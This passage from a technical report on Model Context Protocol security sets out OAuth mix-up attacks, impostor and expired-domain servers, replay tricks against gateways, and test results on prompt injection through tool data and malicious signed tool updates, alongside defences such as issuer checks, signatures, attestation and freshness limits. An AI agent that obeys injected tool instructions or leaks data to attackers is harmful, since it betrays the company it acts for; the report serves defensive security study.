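2. The attacker's server redirects the browser to `login.custody.example`, with a request for access to the custody server that seems to come from the client.
3. The employee sees the custody firm's real login page and approves the request.
4. The custody firm's authorization server sends a code to the client.
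5. The client, which still expects an answer from `login.news.example`, sends the code and its secret there.
6. The attacker uses both to get a token from the custody firm's authorization server, and can now sell the company's ether.

PKCE does not prevent this, because the client gives the attacker the secret. Resource indicators don't prevent it either, because the attacker receives the client's request before the custody firm does and can replace the news server's address with the custody server's.

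An attentive employee might wonder why connecting a news service leads to the custody firm's login page. Lauber, in *Mix Up Attacks in MCP*, describes a version of the attack without this clue. The user's intended MCP server lists two authorization servers, the genuine one and a lookalike with digits in place of some letters, and the user picks the lookalike. The attacker gets a token in the same way but also passes it to the client, which then works normally. The user sees the expected login page and data, so nobody has a reason to investigate. Lauber, a Microsoft product manager who led the working group on these attacks, notes that OAuth specialists have known about them since 2016. They matter more in MCP because it is often not known in advance which clients and authorization servers will connect to each other.

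The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol specification uses the authorization server's issuer identifier, a web address that serves as its name, to stop the attack. Authorization servers SHOULD include the identifier when they send the code, and clients MUST check it when it is present. In technical standards, MUST marks a strict requirement, while SHOULD allows exceptions for good reasons.

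Before opening the login page, the client records the issuer of the authorization server it chose, here `https://login.news.example`. The reply in step 4 carries `https://login.custody.example`. The two differ, so the client must stop before it sends the code to anyone. The client must compare them character by character, so even an extra trailing slash counts as a mismatch.

The attacker cannot get around the check by claiming the custody firm's issuer. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires a client to reject metadata if the issuer it names differs from the issuer whose address the client used to find the metadata. The client must therefore reject metadata from `login.news.example` that names `login.custody.example` as its issuer.

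### When the issuer is missing

An authorization server that sends its issuer must announce this in its metadata. What the client does next depends on both the announcement and the reply:

| Does the metadata announce an issuer? | Issuer in the reply | What the client does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Present | Compares it with the recorded issuer |
| Yes | Missing | Rejects the reply |
| No | Present | Compares it with the recorded issuer |
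| No | Missing | Continues |

An attacker can exploit the last row. During a mix-up, the client follows the metadata of the attacker's authorization server, because that is the server it chose, and the attacker can leave the announcement out. If the custody firm's authorization server doesn't send its issuer, the client will continue with the login and hand over the code. The custody firm can prevent this by sending its issuer, but the company can prevent it only by refusing every authorization server that doesn't send one.

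Lauber (2026), in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses*, proposed the rule as a SHOULD because a MUST would have prevented many clients from logging in to authorization servers that did not yet send an issuer. The maintainers expect to change it to a MUST in a later revision. In another OAuth defence, the client uses a different return address for each authorization server so that it can tell which one has replied. But a client metadata document is a fixed page, and its developer cannot list an address for every authorization server the client may connect to.

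The July revision also clarified that a client must not reuse the credentials it received at registration with a different authorization server. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* lists this among six authorization changes and identifies such reuse as the danger. If the price server starts naming a different authorization server, a client that someone registered by hand should report an error, which might alert the company to a takeover of the price server. A client with a metadata document can use the same identifier everywhere and does not need to register again, so this newer method gives no such warning. The employee might notice only that the login page has changed.

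Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that these changes introduce no fundamentally new ideas about authorization, and that companies with OAuth systems will already know most of them.

### What the client still does not know about the server

Suppose the employee takes the price server's address from a fraudulent listing. The impostor's server requires a login and directs the client to an authorization server that the impostor also runs. This authorization server sends the correct issuer and a token for the impostor's address, and the impostor's price server accepts the token. The client has followed every rule, and every check has passed, because each check compared parts of the impostor's system with each other. According to the specification, the issuer check gives no protection if the client got the expected issuer from an unvalidated source. In MCP, the client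 normally gets it from a document supplied by the server itself.

A familiar login page is not good evidence either. Of the 119 servers whose logins Zhou and colleagues tested in detail, 81 used a second authorization to connect users to an outside service. People who use honest servers are therefore used to seeing another company's login page, and an impostor can also send them to a genuine one.

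The buyer of an expired domain has an even easier task. If the company's client still holds a token for the old price server, it will send that token to the new owner with its next request. The buyer cannot use the token at a custody server that checks the audience, but can ignore it and return a price of 2,700 dollars. The client gets no confirmation that a server has checked its token, so a successful call does not show that the server is the one the token was issued for.

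Requiring a login can even help a dishonest operator. The operator of a public price server with no login may find it hard to tell one customer's requests from another's. If each request carries a token linked to a customer's account, the operator can send a false price to one customer and the correct price to everyone else. An accountant who checks the server from a different account would see the correct price.

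OAuth adds no evidence that the price is correct, but a paid account has other benefits. The company may have a contract with a named provider, and records of who called which tool could help in a dispute. The contract only establishes who is responsible if the company got the server's address from that provider.

### What mutual TLS would add

In an ordinary TLS connection, only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client also presents one and proves that it holds the matching private key. The server can then identify the company's client before checking any token.

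An authorization server can also tie a token to the client's certificate. If the hostile news server copied such a token and sent it to the custody server, the custody server would require proof that the sender holds the private key, which the client never sends. The theft would fail even if the custody server did not check the token's audience. A mix-up would also fail at the sixth step if the custody firm's authorization server required the client's certificate before exchanging a code for a token.

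The standards that MCP lists as the basis for its authorization rules do not include mutual TLS, though developers can add it. A demonstration MCP authorization server from springdoc, a documentation project for the Java framework Spring, advertises support for both client certificates and tokens tied to them. This shows that using mutual TLS with MCP is technically possible, but not that providers do so.

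Mutual TLS suits a company that runs its agent on its own machines and connects it to a few known providers. It is less practical for a desktop application with a million users, each of whom would need a certificate and a safe place for its key. A gateway that decrypts traffic also prevents the server from verifying the client's certificate directly, because the client's TLS connection ends at the gateway and the server receives the gateway's certificate instead.

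Using client certificates gives the company no more proof of the price server's identity than before. The server presents the same kind of certificate for the same domain, and an impostor can request a client certificate as easily as a token. To detect an impostor who bought the domain after it expired, the client would still have to pin the key in the server's certificate, which works just as well without a client certificate.

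### How many servers ask for a login

Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 working remote servers through search engines that index internet-connected machines, and recorded how each one admitted clients:

| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

About 59% therefore used some form of authentication, but only about half of those used OAuth. A fixed key identifies a customer to the server, but the developer usually issues it by hand, and it lacks OAuth's standard process for a user to log in and give consent.

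In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) reports that 380 of 414 servers tested in July 2026, or 91.8%, lacked OAuth, a much higher figure. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is about 70%, counting servers with fixed keys, which also lack OAuth. The remaining difference may come from the choice of servers. Padilla tested only 414 of the study's 640 confirmed servers, and an outsider can more easily test a server that doesn't require an account.

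The security company Wiz reports in *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* that about 70% of exposed servers gave an anonymous caller their full list of tools, and about 42% returned real data when the caller used one. Nearly all of them still accepted the original 2024 version of the protocol, which had no authorization rules. This suggests that the July 2026 checks will take time to spread, but it doesn't show that the servers lack newer protections, since a server may accept an old version only to support older clients.

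Servers that use OAuth often implement it badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Faults in dynamic registration affected 96.6% of the servers, but the researchers had selected servers that supported dynamic registration, so the figure doesn't describe all OAuth servers. They also published their results before the July revision. They assumed that the MCP server itself was honest and looked for ways outsiders could get into users' accounts, so passing their tests would not show that a server's operator could be trusted.

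The lack of a login may be harmless on a server that only publishes prices, because anyone is welcome to the data. It is more serious when the data are private. Zhou and colleagues found a customer-records server that let anyone read more than 5,000 entries, with names, telephone numbers and addresses. The lack of a login can also lead to false data. Padilla counted 687 tools that could run system commands without any access control. A stranger who can run commands on a price server may be able to change its program, and the provider's paying customers would then receive the stranger's prices from the correct address.

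Some servers do not even use TLS. TrendAI's *MCP Security* counted 492 servers with neither client authentication nor encryption. Anyone who controls part of the network between such a server and its client can alter data in transit, for example by changing 3,000 dollars to 2,700.

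## Signed tool definitions and what a signature leaves open

Someone who buys a provider's expired domain can send clients a new definition of `get_price` but cannot sign it with the original provider's key. Shen and colleagues recommend that providers sign tool definitions to protect against impersonation and against servers that change after approval.

A digital signature uses two related keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to calculate a value, the signature, from a file's exact content. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed this content and that nobody has changed it since.

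### Signing a definition with ETDI

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes adding such signatures to MCP. In its Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, the provider signs the whole tool definition, together with a version number and the permissions the tool needs. The client checks the signature before the user or the model sees the tool, using the provider's public key, which it already has, perhaps because the key came with the host application. If the user approves the tool, the client stores its version number and a hash of the definition. Any later change requires a new signed version and a new approval.

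Suppose the company approved version 1.0 of `get_price`, which returns the current market price according to its description. The client later receives a description that promises a 24-hour average. What happens next depends on who made the change and how:

| What happened | Signature check | Comparison with the approved version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone without the provider's key edited the description | Fails | Not reached | The client rejects the tool |
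| An impostor signed the new description with their own key | Fails | Not reached | The client rejects the tool |
| The provider signed it but kept the number 1.0 | Passes | The hash differs | The client asks for approval |
| The provider signed it as version 1.1 | Passes | The version differs | The client asks for approval |

Pinning would also flag all four changes, but the employee would have to find out who made them. With a signature, the client can reject the first two itself and ask the employee only about changes signed with the provider's key.

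Two other cases pass the signature check. An attacker can send an older definition that the provider did sign, and under ETDI each client can choose to allow, warn about or block old versions. The provider can also change the program without changing the definition. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool that starts searching the user's documents while still labelled version 1.0. They propose including in the definition a hash of the API contract, a file that describes the inputs and outputs of the service behind the tool. This could reveal a new input, but not a change in how the service calculates an output, such as multiplying a price by 0.9. The provider also supplies the hash, so a dishonest provider can leave the old one in place.

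Bhatt and colleagues published demonstration code but no measurements of the attacks it stops or the time it adds.

### Signed statements about a server

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a design from Metere's company, Enclawed, which wanted its agent to use Google's Gmail, Calendar and Drive servers without letting the model call every tool they offer. In this design, a server publishes a signed statement at a fixed web address. The statement names the server and its publisher, and gives the most sensitive level of data the server may handle.

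The host keeps a list of signers it trusts and the highest level each may vouch for. Before the first tool call, it checks the signature, the signer and the level. If the statement lists web addresses, the server must be at one of them. The host also keeps a list of permitted tools for each server and refuses calls to any other tool before they reach the network. If the price server later added a tool for selling ether, the agent could not call it.

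"Attested" here means only that a trusted signer has vouched for the server. The statement contains no evidence of which program the server is running. Metere leaves other defences to handle the misuse of permitted tools.

Enclawed's software passed all 48 of its tests. In a further trial, a language model generated 14,378 forged statements and 27,025 tool names meant to get past the list of permitted tools. The software rejected them all. This was almost certain in advance, because the list accepts only exact matches and the model did not have a trusted signer's private key. A smaller, more informative set of attacks showed that an earlier version accepted a statement issued for one host when another host presented it, and Metere then added the check on web addresses. The list of addresses is still optional, so a statement without one can be reused elsewhere. Metere gives no figures for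 the delay these checks add.

Google's servers do not publish such a statement, so Enclawed skips this check for them and relies on its own signed extension, which contains the servers' addresses and permitted tools.

### Evidence of the running program

Remote attestation provides evidence of which code a remote machine is running. Typically, a security chip records hashes of the software as it loads and signs the record with a key that the software cannot read. A verifier sends a new random value for the chip to include in the signed record, so that nobody can pass off an old record as current. The verifier then compares the hashes with those of the approved program. This could address the main weakness of pinning, which is that the company never sees a remote server's code.

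Ding, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ACLE-MCP*, apply attestation to individual tool calls. Their system issues a lease, a short-lived permission for one limited action by one program:

1. The host sets the limits of the call, such as the tool, its inputs and the other services the server may contact.
2. A verifier obtains evidence from the provider's machine and checks which program is running.
3. A lease issuer combines the limits, the verifier's result and the client's OAuth login into a signed lease. The lease is tied to the client's key, so a thief cannot use a copy.
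4. A gate on the provider's side checks the lease immediately before the tool runs. It refuses the call if the program differs, the evidence is too old or the request exceeds the limits.

For some actions, the lease also requires a signed receipt that records what the tool did. Ding and colleagues removed one check at a time and counted how many of 190 simulated attacks the system still blocked:

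| Check removed | Attacks blocked | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | None |
| Proof of who sent the request | 170 | Reused tokens and leases passed to another client |
| Age of the evidence | 170 | Calls that relied on outdated evidence |
| Evidence of the running program | 160 | Altered or substituted programs |
| Limits on other services | 160 | Undeclared intermediaries |
| Receipts | 150 | Missing or forged receipts |

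The researchers designed the attacks around these checks, so the counts show that each check works but not which attacks are most common in practice.

Evidence also goes out of date quickly. The tests simulated cases in which the program's state could change between the check and the call. The system blocked all of them when it accepted evidence up to 50 milliseconds old, 60% when the limit was 500 milliseconds, and none when it was five seconds. These figures depend on the delays built into the tests, but they show why a single check at connection time is not enough for a large sale.

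In a separate test with an AI agent, 95% of normal calls finished within 15.34 milliseconds, compared with 12.20 milliseconds using OAuth alone. The test used a simulated verifier that could reuse recent results, so the extra 3.14 milliseconds does not include the time real attestation hardware would add.

For the price server, attestation could reveal that the provider had replaced the approved program with one that returns a 24-hour average. But someone must inspect the program before approving it, because a program with a hidden multiplication by 0.9 would also pass attestation if it had been approved. Ding and colleagues also assume that the gate is honest and that no request can bypass it. Since the gate is on the provider's side, their system protects customers better against a compromised program at an honest provider than against a dishonest provider.

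### Signed tools that leak data

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the signed program itself is malicious. A signature covers a hidden routine along with the rest of the code. In 2024, for example, releases of the compression software XZ contained a backdoor even though a maintainer had signed them.

The researchers built five MCP servers, for tasks such as reading documents and sending email, and wrote 52 signed updates that contained hidden code. Each update did its advertised job. They planted a unique random marker in every confidential item and recorded all data that reached five test destinations. A run counted as a leak if a marker reached a destination that was not allowed to see it. They made 153 attack runs under each form of protection:

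| Protection | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Signature and pinned publisher key | 114 (74.5%) |
| Signature, plus labels that track confidential data in tool results | 108 (70.6%) |
| As above, plus limits on files and destinations | 51 (33.3%) |
| As above, plus a new process for every call | 15 (9.8%) |
| One clean copy of the tool per call, holding all the data | 9 (5.9%) |
| Separate clean copies for destinations with different access | 0 |

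The signature check correctly accepted every update, because the publisher had signed them all. The check was therefore not the reason that 39 runs in the first row had no leak. In six of the 114 runs with a leak, the agent, not the tool, forwarded the data.

Limiting where a tool can send data does not stop it from leaking data through a service it is allowed to use. One of the altered tools kept a salary sheet from an earlier call and later attached it to an invoice sent to a permitted text-recognition service. MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta, stopped tools from contacting unlisted machines when its strongest controls were on, but it did not prevent this leak in any of the three trials of each of its seven configurations.

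Aun and colleagues' own defence, germline execution, keeps a clean process that never receives user data and makes disposable copies of it for each call. Each copy gets only the data that its destination may see, so malicious code has no forbidden data to send and the defence does not need to recognise it. Calls that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, and one that needed three took 97. In 780 calls, four official MCP servers gave the same answers with the defence as without it, except for the time shown by a clock tool, but their median delays rose from 1.2–18.4 milliseconds to 39–110.

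The researchers wrote the attacks themselves, and could detect a marker only in encodings they had prepared for. They could not apply this copying to remote servers, which run on someone else's machine. Their defence also addresses only leaks, not false answers. It could stop a local price tool from sending an outsider the amount of ether the company holds, but the tool could still return a false price of 2,700 dollars.

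### Dishonest signers and stolen keys

The engineer behind `postmark-mcp` could have signed the version that copied customers' emails. The usual defense against a dishonest signer is a transparency log, a public record of signatures that nobody can delete from unnoticed. If clients accept only logged releases, a provider cannot secretly give one customer a special version. The log also preserves evidence against the signer, but someone still has to examine the releases for malicious code. In Aun and colleagues' tests, a code scan flagged only one of the 52 malicious updates once the code was disguised, and a short trial run with decoy data flagged 28.

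Someone who steals an honest provider's private key can sign a malicious update that passes the signature check. Short-lived certificates reduce this risk. With Sigstore, an open-source signing service, a developer logs in and receives a certificate that lasts only minutes, and a public log records the signature. This leaves no long-term key to steal, but a thief who takes over the developer's account can still obtain a certificate. A developer who checks the log may notice the unfamiliar entry. A provider can also require keys from two people for each release, so that one stolen key is not enough.

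### Signed programs and unsigned data

A signature on the price server's program does not cover the price it fetches from an exchange. The exchange could sign its own prices, and the server could pass on both the price and the signature. The company would then detect an operator who multiplied the price by 0.9, but not an error by the exchange. If the server averaged prices from five exchanges, the company would need all five signed prices and a way to check the calculation. Ding and colleagues' leases can restrict which services a program contacts, but only if the provider declares those services or the gate can see the traffic.

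Programs can also fetch code that the signature does not cover, such as newer versions of the libraries they use. In Chen and colleagues' tests, newer library versions altered three tools. Providers can prevent this by including the libraries in the signed package, but the signature will then also cover any malicious library in the package. One of Aun and colleagues' updates changed only a library, and it leaked data in all three runs protected by a signature and a pinned key.

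### Who issues and revokes keys

To check a signature, a client needs to know which public key belongs to which tool provider. Bhatt and colleagues suggest supplying the keys with the host application, in a trusted registry or through certificate authorities. In another version of ETDI, an identity provider, a company that handles logins, vouches for each tool and can withdraw its approval. Whoever fills this role can vouch for an impostor by mistake.

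Metere lets each organisation choose its own trusted signers. This suits a bank with a few approved servers, but a host that does not know the signer or the format cannot use a signed statement. Metere therefore proposes that MCP's maintainers standardise the format and leave the choice of signers to each organisation.

Clients could also look up keys through domain names, as the official registry does when publishers log in. But someone who bought an expired domain could then replace the key, so the signature would lose its advantage over an ordinary certificate.

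Revoking a key works only if clients find out about it. A client that cannot reach the revocation service must either stop using the tool or trust a key that may be stolen. With short-lived certificates, clients do not face this choice for future signatures, because a thief soon loses the ability to sign. Short-lived certificates do not withdraw a malicious release the thief has already signed, so clients still need a list of bad releases. In Metere's design, a signer's key can expire but an individual statement cannot, and online revocation is future work.

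### Adoption by late 2026

There is no public sign that a major client or registry has adopted ETDI, Metere's statements, ACLE-MCP or germline execution. Metere reports that Enclawed uses the statements in its products. The other three are demonstrations or prototypes. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues noted that MCP's security group still listed tool identity and changes in running servers as open problems.

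A separate proposal, *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), would add signatures to tool definitions and messages. Sharif submitted a second version to the IETF in August, but it is still a draft.

Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security, recommended signing packages or tool definitions where feasible. Several platforms now check packages:

- **Docker**, whose software packages programs as container images, signs the MCP servers it builds and publishes evidence of how it built them. It does not control how outside developers build the other servers in its catalogue. Its MCP Gateway can verify an image's signature before using it.
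- **ToolHive**, a program for running MCP servers, can require proof that an image came from the expected GitHub repository and build process, according to Stacklok's *From unknown to verified*. This would expose a copy built from an impostor's repository, provided that ToolHive's records name the right one.
- **Windows** has its own registry of MCP servers. In Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025), the company promised to list only servers that meet basic security criteria. By default, the registry excludes servers without a package identity, which developers normally obtain by using Microsoft's signed MSIX format. Users can lower this protection in the settings.

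These checks apply to programs that users install, so none of them covers the remote price server in the ether example.

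## Stale and replayed data: timestamps, nonces and cache lifetimes

A signature on a tool definition or a message can show who wrote it, but not whether the data are current. Suppose ether cost $2,700 at noon yesterday and costs $3,000 at noon today, when the agent calls `get_price`. The reply arrives one second after the server signed it and still contains yesterday's price:

| Event | Time | Age when the reply arrives |
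|---|---|---|
| The exchange observed a price of $2,700 | Yesterday, noon | Fact: 24 hours |
| The price server stored a copy of that price | Yesterday, 2 p.m. | Copy: 22 hours |
| The price server signed its reply | Today, one second before noon | Message: 1 second |

The company needs to know how old the fact is, but most defences proposed for MCP limit the age of the message or the cached copy.

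### Recognising a repeated message

Replay means sending an old, genuine message again as if it were new. TLS normally prevents outsiders on the network from doing this, but it does not stop someone who controls a gateway that decrypts the company's messages.

In January, Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, proposed an extension to MCP called AttestMCP, which adds three items to each message:

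- **A timestamp** gives the time at which the sender wrote the message.
- **A nonce** is a value that the sender uses only once, in this case 32 random bytes.
- **A message authentication code** is a short value calculated from the message and a secret key that both sides hold. Someone without the key cannot change the message and calculate a matching code.

The client rejects messages more than 30 seconds old. It also remembers 1,000 nonces for each server and rejects any message that repeats one. Suppose the price server sends a reply of $2,700 at 9:00:00, and an attacker at the gateway tries to misuse it:

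| What the attacker does | What the client finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers it again at noon | The timestamp is three hours old | Rejected |
| Changes the timestamp to noon and delivers it again | The authentication code does not match | Rejected |
| Delivers it again at 9:00:10 | The nonce is already in memory | Rejected |
| Holds back the original and delivers it once, at 9:00:25 | The code matches, the timestamp is valid and the nonce is new | Accepted |

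The client needs nonces because an attacker could otherwise repeat any message for 30 seconds, and it needs timestamps so that it doesn't have to remember every nonce forever. Neither detects a short delay, as the last row shows, but the price of ether seldom changes much in 25 seconds.

Maloyan and Namiot do not describe how the client and server agree on the secret key. The 30-second limit requires their clocks to agree, since a client would reject every message from a server whose clock was 40 seconds slow.

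### More than 1,000 messages in 30 seconds

A memory of 1,000 nonces covers the full 30 seconds only if the server sends no more than about 33 messages a second. Maloyan and Namiot do not say what the client should do when the memory is full. If it forgets the oldest nonce to make room, a message can still have a valid timestamp after the client has forgotten its nonce. At *r* messages a second, the memory reaches back 1,000/*r* seconds, so above 33 messages a second an attacker can replay a message during the last

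30 − 1,000/*r* seconds

of its validity. At 40 messages a second, the client forgets a nonce from 12:00:00 at 12:00:25. An attacker who repeats the message at 12:00:27 will succeed, because its timestamp is only 27 seconds old. At 100 messages a second, the gap grows from 5 seconds to 20.

The client could instead refuse new messages until old nonces expire. This would prevent the replay, but the company would lose genuine replies at busy times. Keeping every nonce for 30 seconds, however many there are, is better. Even at 1,000 messages a second, the client would store only 30,000 nonces of 32 bytes each, or about one megabyte. A company that requests a few prices an hour will never reach the limit, but a gateway that serves thousands of employees might.

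The client can avoid the problem by choosing the nonce itself. It puts a new random value in each request, and the server must include that value in its authenticated reply. The client accepts a reply only if the value matches a pending request, so it needs no list of old nonces, and it can measure any delay with its own clock. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a protocol for remote attestation, uses nonces this way. Its formal model requires that the party checking the evidence issued the nonce and accepts it only once. *Agent Capability Negotiation and Binding Protocol (ACNBP)* (2025) keeps timestamps and sender-chosen nonces but adds sequence numbers so the recipient can detect out-of-order messages.

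### AttestMCP's test results

AttestMCP does more than detect replays. It also requires certificates that list what a server may do, labels text that comes from a server, and asks the user before data from one server can influence a call to another. Maloyan and Namiot tested the whole package with five MCP servers, three models and 847 attack scenarios:

| Attack | Success without AttestMCP | Success with AttestMCP |
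|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in data that a server retrieves | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool results | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| One server influencing the use of another | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Misuse of a server's ability to send prompts to the model | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| All attacks | 52.8% | 12.4% |

None of these attacks is a replay, so the results do not show how well the timestamps and nonces work. The tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which newer models have long since replaced. MCP's July 2026 revision also deprecated sampling, the feature that the attacks in the fourth row use.

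How much AttestMCP hinders users is also uncertain. In a separate comparison, agents completed 94.2% of their tasks under MCP's normal rules and 87.4% when the user had to approve each flow of data between servers, which is AttestMCP's default. But user approval reduced attacks between servers only to 31.7% in this comparison. Forbidding these flows reduced attacks to 8.7%, the same figure as in the table above, but agents then completed only 61.8% of their tasks. Maloyan and Namiot do not explain how AttestMCP reached the table's 8.7% with user approval. They also assumed that users read approval requests carefully.

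Replay protection takes very little time. Looking up and storing a nonce took a median of 0.1 milliseconds, and calculating the authentication code took 0.3. The full set of checks took 8.3 milliseconds for the first message and 2.4 for later ones.

### The NSA's advice and repeated orders

In May 2026, the NSA advised developers to use expiry times, include data for recognising repeats, and tie each request cryptographically to its time and context. It did not recommend a particular format or number of seconds. Context matters because an attacker can pass off a genuine reply to one request as the reply to another. For example, if a server's reply contains only the number 2,700, an attacker could present a price in euros as the price in dollars. Identifying the request in the authenticated part of the reply prevents this.

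The NSA also warned that MCP does not require servers to expire, renew or revoke access tokens. Someone who obtains a token may be able to send requests as the company long after the login. The July revision removed MCP's session identifiers, so attackers can no longer reuse those. But a stolen token still works until it expires or the authorization server revokes it.

An honest client can also repeat an order by accident. According to the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 changelog, servers no longer redeliver messages after a broken connection, and the client must issue the request again with a new identifier. Repeating a price lookup is harmless, but suppose the custody server has sold 100 ETH and the connection breaks before its reply arrives. The client repeats the order, and the server sells another 100 ETH. A nonce would not prevent this, because the second request is a new message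 with a new nonce. The selling tool needs an order number as an input, so that the server can recognise the repeated order and return the original result.

### Lifetimes for cached copies

A cache is a store of copies kept for reuse. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), part of the July revision, defines two fields that tell a client how it may reuse a server's response. The first, `ttlMs`, is a lifetime in milliseconds. The client should treat the response as fresh while

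current time < time of receipt + `ttlMs`

and should fetch it again when it next needs it after that. The other field, `cacheScope`, is either `public`, which lets a gateway give the same copy to any user, or `private`, which limits reuse to the same login. The fields apply to six operations, and calling a tool is not one of them:

| Operation | What the server returns | Carries the two fields? |
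|---|---|---|
| `server/discover` | Its protocol versions, capabilities and identity | Yes |
| `tools/list` | Tool definitions | Yes |
| `prompts/list` | Ready-made prompts | Yes |
| `resources/list` | A list of data items | Yes |
| `resources/templates/list` | Patterns for the addresses of data items | Yes |
| `resources/read` | The content of a data item | Yes |
| `tools/call` | A tool result | No |

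The reply from `get_price` therefore has no cache lifetime, though the tool's definition does. The provider would have to state a lifetime for the price if it offered the price as a resource instead.

Even then, the lifetime would not show how old the price was when it arrived. A server can send yesterday's price with a lifetime of one second. The client will discard it after a second, ask again and receive the same price. The specification calls the lifetime a hint because the data may change before the lifetime ends.

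A gateway can also make a client use a copy for longer than its intended lifetime. Suppose the gateway stores a public response with a five-minute lifetime at 12:00 and passes it to a client at 12:04. The client counts five minutes from receipt, so it may use the copy until 12:09. The gateway could shorten the lifetime before passing the response on, but the caching rules do not require this. The rules also let a client keep using an expired copy if it cannot fetch a new one, so an attacker who blocks the connection may be able to keep the client using old data.

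*TTL for list results*, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal that introduced the fields, acknowledges that a malicious server could set a very long lifetime. It considers the risk minimal because clients can ignore the value. According to MCP's *Caching hints*, the client in the official Python kit follows the server's value by default but never keeps a copy for more than 24 hours. It returns an error when it cannot replace an expired copy.

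A day is still long enough for a stale tool definition to cause a costly misunderstanding. If the provider changes `get_price` to return a 24-hour average and accurately updates the description, a client that has cached the old definition could still present the tool to the model as returning the current price. The server can send a notification that makes the client discard its copy, but only if the client has subscribed to them.

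### How old the copies are in practice

The company cannot see what the price server or its upstream source keeps in a cache. AI search services, which fetch web pages to answer questions, show how long the resulting delay can be. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) asked four of these services for values that only rise, such as the number of the latest block on the Ethereum blockchain. They repeated the questions every 45 minutes for about three days and compared the answers with their own record of the true values. Google's answers were almost always current. OpenAI's were typically about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven.

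Websites can specify how long a copy of a page remains usable, much as `ttlMs` does, but this had no visible effect on the delays. On the researchers' own test pages, about 60% of OpenAI's follow-up answers were still out of date even after it had fetched the updated page. Nothing in the answers showed how old they were, and only Anthropic's API reported when it had retrieved a page. An MCP server that gets its data through such a service could pass on the same delay without its provider knowing.

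A cache does more harm when its owner doesn't refresh it often enough for the data it holds. *ChurnBench* (2026) tested agents on 180 tasks with cached data. When the cache was a day old, the agents made seven errors from outdated data whether or not the system refreshed it. When it was 28 days old, they made eleven times as many such errors with refreshing switched off as with it on. Switching it off did not affect contract terms, because the system gave them a lifetime of 30 days, compared with one day for some other records.

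Cache lifetimes matched to the data can considerably reduce stale errors. In *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026), the stale-error rate was 14.9% for a cache with ordinary lifetimes and 0.1% for one trained to account for how quickly different kinds of information change. However, the trained cache could reuse its copies much less often on two outside sets of questions, because it had learned the patterns of its own benchmark.

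### Whether agents notice old data

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested what agents do when an MCP tool returns outdated data without an error message. It ran ten such scenarios with each of five combinations of model and agent software. To pass, an agent had to point out that the data might be out of date. The agents passed five scenarios on average, with a range of four to six. When a tool timed out instead, they averaged 8.6 out of ten.

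In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. The result included the year, but three of the five agents presented the figure as current. The other two gave a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion. Mazumder and Lia then tried several fixes on the weakest agent, such as repeating failed calls and filtering out injected instructions. The agent passed three or four of the ten scenarios with each fix. They concluded that the software around the model should check timestamps or enforce rules on how recent a source must be.

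The test was small, and its models included Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, so newer models may do better when a result contains a date. No model can reliably recognise an old price that has no date. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models with plausible but wrong tool results, but omitted outdated values because the agents would have needed evidence about time that the test did not give them. Other kinds of silent error in *RITE* cut the agents' success roughly in half. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) does not test outdated tool results either, and lists them only as a future test.

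The conversation can act as a cache without a lifetime. If the agent looked up the price at 9 a.m. and the employee orders a sale at noon, the model may reuse the 9 a.m. price in its context instead of calling `get_price` again. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) warns that models without a sense of elapsed time may rely on outdated context or call tools again when nothing has changed. AttestMCP cannot prevent the model from reusing an old price, because the server sends no message for the client to check.

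### A limit on the age of the fact

To control the age of the price itself, the client needs to know when the upstream source observed it. The company could require the following steps, which ordinary software should carry out so that they do not depend on the model's judgement:

1. The tool result must contain the price, the name of the upstream source and the time at which that source observed the price.
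2. The client subtracts the observation time from the current time. It rejects the price if the result exceeds the limit for the task, or if the observation time is in the future by more than a small allowance for differences between clocks.
3. If the time is missing or unreadable, the client stops. It does not substitute the time at which the message arrived.
4. The client repeats the check immediately before a sale. If the employee took ten minutes to approve it, the agent has to fetch a new price.

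MCP's optional modification time doesn't reliably show how old the data is, because it could be the time the server wrote its reply. A provider can instead require a field such as `observed_at` in the tool's output format. MCP's rules for tools then oblige the server to supply the field. The client's usual format check will fail if the field is missing, but the client still has to apply the age limit itself.

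The right limit depends on how fast the fact changes and how much an error would cost. Suppose the price of ether typically moves by 4% in a day and each movement is independent of the last. The typical change then grows with the square root of time:

typical change = 4% × √(age in days)

For a sale of 100 ETH at about $3,000 each, this gives:

| Age of the price | Typical change | Effect on a $300,000 sale |
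|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.07% | About $220 |
| 5 minutes | 0.24% | About $700 |
| 1 hour | 0.82% | About $2,450 |
| 24 hours | 4% | $12,000 |

A 30-second limit on the price's age would be reasonable for this sale. In a crash the price moves much faster than the formula implies, so the company might also want to set a minimum sale price for the agent. An hour-old price would do for a rough answer to an employee's question.

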